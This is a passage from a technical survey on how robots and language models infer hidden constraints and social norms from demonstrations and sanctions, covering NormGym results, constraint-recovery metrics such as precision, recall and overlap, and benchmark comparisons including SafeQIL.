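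However, norms differ between groups, and language models have assumptions about those groups. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that the norms models apply when judging people vary even within one family of models, and also with the gender and region that people's names suggest. Assuming shared norms speeds up learning, but a robot can learn the wrong rules if it pools data from day and night staff who follow different ones. Learning separate constraints for each group, as in an earlier section, helps only if the learner can tell the groups apart. A language model's initial guess about the norms is safer to use if the robot can revise it based on how the local group reacts.

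Sanctions, meaning expressions of disapproval or punishments, are evidence that a norm exists. Suppose a colleague who sees someone prop a door open objects 20% of the time if there is a norm against it, and 1% of the time otherwise. A single objection multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 20. But if colleagues saw 24 such cases and objected only once, the 23 silences outweigh the objection, and the evidence favors no norm by about 7 to 1. If they saw only four cases and objected to one, the evidence favors the norm by about 11 to 1. A robot inferring the norm therefore needs to know who was watching in each case.

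An explanation can also reveal where a rule applies. A robot told "Keep that door shut, or smoke will spread" can infer that the rule covers other fire doors but not cupboard doors.

### Language models as newcomers

Recent tests give language models both behavior and reactions to learn from. In *SCENE* (2026), a model joins a group chat whose members follow a hidden norm, such as responding to bad news with jokes instead of sympathy. The model has to infer the norm from what the others write and how they respond to its mistakes. *Reading the Room* (2026) prompts a model to infer what each speaker believes the norm is and how strongly that speaker is teaching or enforcing it.

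NormGym measures whether models can learn norms they could not already know. Li and colleagues invented 50 arbitrary rules about things like which door to use or what shape a queue should take. A model spends 200 steps in a simulated community, where a red X marks anyone who breaks the hidden rule. It must then complete new tasks without breaking the rule. The table shows results on the familiar layout.

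| Newcomer | Completed the task without violations | Average task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human on each of 25 rules | 88.0% | 100% |
| Planner that ignores the rule | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when told the rule, so its main difficulty was inferring the rule. The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it overstates typical human performance because it uses the best of about four people on each rule.

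Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could distinguish common behavior from required behavior. Using the eight rules GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, they gave all the other agents a habit that no rule required. The model never treated the habit as the norm, and it scored 100% on six of the eight rules. This is encouraging, but the test covered only rules the model had already followed perfectly.

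The models made much poorer use of other agents' behavior. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behavior. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another social group. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in the game draws a sanction, so one of these moves should have been enough to disprove the belief. The model revised it only after receiving a sanction itself.

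Li and colleagues then trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions. Its success on new rules of the same kind rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents. A care robot with this weakness would have to offend people to learn their norms. Their reactions would also help it less than reactions helped the models in NormGym, because a colleague who disapproves may not mention it until the end of the shift, or may never mention it.

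## How is it judged whether a constraint was recovered?

Li and colleagues could check what the models had learned in NormGym because they had invented the rules themselves. In most tests of constraint inference, researchers likewise add a constraint to a simulator, hide it from the learner and compare the result with the truth afterwards. Some researchers check whether the learner behaves like the expert, others whether it found the true constraint, and a few whether it stays safe in a new setting. A learner can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

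### Two learners with no violations

Suppose a grid has 100 cells and the true constraint forbids ten of them. Five lie across the shortest route to the goal, and the other five are in a corner that an agent has no reason to enter. One learner forbids 40 cells, including all ten, but leaves the expert's detour open. Another forbids only the five cells on the shortest route. An agent that plans under either learned constraint takes the detour, so it earns as much as the expert and never violates the true constraint.

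To compare the constraints themselves, let $F$ be the set of truly forbidden cells and $\hat F$ the set that the learner forbids. Three common scores are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\hat F\cap F|}{|\hat F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\hat F\cap F|}{|F|},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|\hat F\cap F|}{|\hat F\cup F|}.$$

Precision is the share of the learner's inferred prohibitions that are real, and recall is the share of real prohibitions that the learner found. Overlap, also called intersection over union, falls when the learner infers a false prohibition or misses a real one.

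| | Learner one | Learner two |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on the original task | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 25% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 50% |
| Overlap | 25% | 50% |
| Cells classified correctly | 70% | 95% |
| Goal moves behind the corner | Safe, but may find no route | Enters forbidden cells |

Learner two has the higher overlap, even though it is the one that becomes dangerous when the goal moves. Overlap counts missed and false prohibitions equally, so a designer who cares mainly about safety should check recall separately. The share of correctly classified cells is even less informative, because a learner that forbade nothing would score 90%. Scobee and Sastry's false positive rate is one minus precision, so it does not count missed constraints.

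Violation rates can also mislead. A robot that breaks a limit once in every 1,000-step run has a violation rate of 0.1% if we count steps and 100% if we count runs. A robot that stands still may have no violations, so researchers usually report the reward too.

### Good behavior, poor constraint, and the reverse

A learned constraint can cover nearly all of the truly forbidden region and also rule out much that is safe. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) taught a simulated robot arm to reach a goal among tall cylinders, using ten demonstrations. Two versions of their method, which differed in how the arm planned its motion, identified 94% and 99.9% of the truly forbidden region (recall), but only 48% and 42% of what they marked as forbidden was truly forbidden (precision).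 The arm broke the true constraint in fewer than 0.5% of steps.

In another of their tests, the constraint to be inferred was a limit on the arm's speed. The overlap was 0.87, much higher than the 0.46 and 0.42 for the cylinders, yet 3.5% of steps broke the limit. Anwar and colleagues' method had an overlap of 0.77 and broke the limit in 28% of steps. A likely reason is that an arm meant to finish quickly moves as fast as the inferred limit allows, so even a small error at the boundary can lead to violations. Overlap gives such an error no more weight than one deep inside the forbidden region.

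Agents can also behave differently under equally good constraints. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) reran an experiment in which Anwar and colleagues' likelihood method had earned more reward than a plain classifier. The two learned constraints overlapped equally well with the true one. But the classifier had settled at 0.5 for states that both the expert and the policy visited, which added a cost to safe steps. Because the cost budget was zero, the Lagrange multiplier kept rising and held the reward down. When Peng and Billard counted only outputs below 0.2 as forbidden, the multiplier leveled off and the reward caught up.

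A planner can violate a constraint even when it is given the correct one. In the four mazes that Zhang and colleagues used, a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time steps in forbidden areas because its steering clipped corners. It spent 4% to 9% there with the maps from Counterfactual KKT, and 14% to 21% with those from ICSDICE. Comparing these results with the one for the true map helps separate violations caused by steering from those caused by errors in the learned constraints.

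### A common benchmark

Early researchers mostly built their own test environments, which made their results hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) assembled a shared set of tasks with five simulated robots, a highway-driving simulator and some small grids. They added a constraint to each task that an agent would break if it didn't know about it. They trained an expert agent with the true constraint, recorded its runs and discarded those with violations.

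The highway simulator replays drone recordings of traffic on German highways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. The surrounding cars therefore move as people drove them, but another trained agent drives the expert car.

Liu and colleagues compared their own variational method, which learns a distribution over how permissible each state-action pair is, with three others: an adapted imitation method, a plain classifier and the likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues. The table gives the share of test runs that broke the true constraint.

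| Task | True constraint | Imitation | Classifier | Anwar and colleagues | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Position at least −3 | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum on a cart | Position at least −0.015 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | Position at most 0.5 | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
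| Highway, speed | At most 40 m/s | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | At least 20 m | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best throughout. The variational method earned the most reward before any violation on four of the seven tasks. Imitation had the fewest violations on the highway, but its average rewards there were −19 and −17, while those of the other methods ranged from about −1 to 5. Its cars left the road much more often, so their low violation rates do not indicate good driving.

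Liu and colleagues also used random actions to create demonstrations that violated the constraint. As the share of flawed demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%, the learned policies generally broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%. Random noise in the robots' movements did little harm until it became large. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations because it led to stricter constraints.

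### What a single threshold hides

Every constraint in the table is one limit on one quantity. Finding the constraint is still hard because the highway learner observes 76 features and has to work out which one is limited. But these tasks don't test whether a method can learn a curved boundary, an obstacle with free space on all sides, or a gap that should grow with speed.

These scores can also hide excessive caution. The running robot earns reward for the distance it covers, and the constraint blocks the region behind it. An agent that runs forward never comes near the limit of −3, so a learned limit of −1 could lead to the same score. Even a learner that forbids everything behind the starting line could look perfect.

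This seems to happen on the grids in the same benchmark. On four maps of 49 cells, three of the four methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the recovered constraints differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. The terms meant to keep them small had little effect.

Liu and colleagues also chose the highway limits to suit the simulator. They tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but many recorded cars were already going faster when their scenario began. A gap of 60 meters would have matched the common two-second rule at 30 m/s, but agents trained with that limit often drove off the road to keep their distance. The limit of 20 meters is only two thirds of a second at that speed. A method that recovers it has found the simulator's rule, which may differ from the one careful drivers follow.

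### SafeQIL and human demonstrations

In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their method, SafeQIL, with human demonstrators. SafeQIL trains a network to classify whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. In unfamiliar states, a penalty replaces the task reward, and training discourages the agent from assigning any action a higher value than the demonstrator's action in a similar state.

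For each of four simulated tasks, a person steered the robot by keyboard through 40 runs without incurring any cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros reran the competing constraint methods using each method's official code. They tried all the published settings on the first task and then adjusted one coefficient for each task. The table shows average reward and cost over three training runs. For Anwar and colleagues' method, it reports results from the setting with the lower cost.

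| Reward / cost | SafeQIL | Variational | Anwar and colleagues | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | −0.5 / 43 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle between boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 8.2 / 34 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | −15.8 / 146 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
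| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.2 / 179 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently lowers costs compared with the methods that infer constraints. Their figures support this for Anwar and colleagues' method, but the variational method had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. On the pushing task, the difference was tiny compared with the variation between runs. SafeQIL's clearer advantage is that it lost less reward on the two car tasks, though its reward was negative on both. No method came close to the person's zero cost.

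One evaluation ranks methods partly by the percentage reduction in cost divided by the percentage loss of reward, both relative to an agent without constraints. On the pushing task, Anwar and colleagues' method cut cost by 27% and lost 23% of the reward, for a ratio of 1.16. SafeQIL cut cost by 77%, but its ratio was only 0.54. The ratio is a poor guide if safety comes first, because it ranks Anwar and colleagues' method higher even though its agent incurred about three times the cost of SafeQIL's.

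Their most surprising result was that nearly every method generally got worse when they increased the demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320 on two of the tasks. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, so similar situations came with conflicting actions. Benchmarks that use demonstrations from a trained expert agent with a fixed policy can't reveal this problem.

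### Testing in a new setting

The third kind of test matters to the dispute over whether a penalty can replace a separate constraint, because the two can look equally good until the reward changes. A convincing test keeps the learned constraint fixed, trains a new policy in each new environment and then counts violations of the true constraint. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order of events, follows this procedure in ten new environments for one task and four for each of two others, with 1,000 runs in each environment.

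The comparison in *ILCL* includes methods whose constraints depend only on the current state and action. If those methods fail, it may be because they cannot express a rule such as "knock before entering", even if they infer simpler rules well.

Many transfer tests are less thorough. Peng and Billard learned a constraint that keeps a robot away from four cups, then changed the start and goal positions. The robot still avoided the cups, but the paper shows this in pictures and reports no violation rate.

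The "true" constraint may also change when the dynamics do. If a car can no longer stop before a wall, the learner is right to forbid that state, but an overlap score based on the wall alone counts this as an error. Zhang and colleagues computed their maze scores at zero velocity, where this problem doesn't arise because a stationary robot can still stay out of the obstacle. The scores therefore can't show whether the constraint would suit a robot with different brakes.

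### Several rules, stated confidence and real drivers

Real drivers follow many rules at once, and obeying one rule can hide a learner's failure to recover another. If a car slows down to keep its distance in heavy traffic, it may never reach the speed limit, so a learner that has missed the speed limit won't violate either rule until the road clears. When Liu and colleagues combined their speed and distance limits, which are still far fewer rules than ordinary driving involves, the violation rates stayed about the same as with one limit, but the rewards fell considerably.

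Methods that report probabilities should also be tested on whether those probabilities are accurate. If a learner gives each of 100 cells a 90% chance of being forbidden, about 90 of them should be forbidden. Predictions for neighboring cells tend to be right or wrong together, so researchers would have to repeat the test with many different constraints. Liu and colleagues' variational method produces such probabilities, but they scored it on violations and reward, which don't measure whether the probabilities are accurate.

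Nobody knows the true constraint behind recordings of real traffic. Researchers can set aside the recordings of some careful drivers and check whether the learned constraint forbids what those drivers did. This would expose many of learner one's false prohibitions, but learner two would pass, because careful drivers don't enter the five cells it missed. To find those cells, researchers have to ask people about places where nobody drove.

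A controlled experiment can record how people behave under a known constraint, as Scobee and Sastry did with volunteers walking around an obstacle. Papadopoulos and Vouros have published their keyboard recordings, and the simulator computes the true costs. Other researchers could use the recordings and costs to measure the precision and recall of constraints learned from people.
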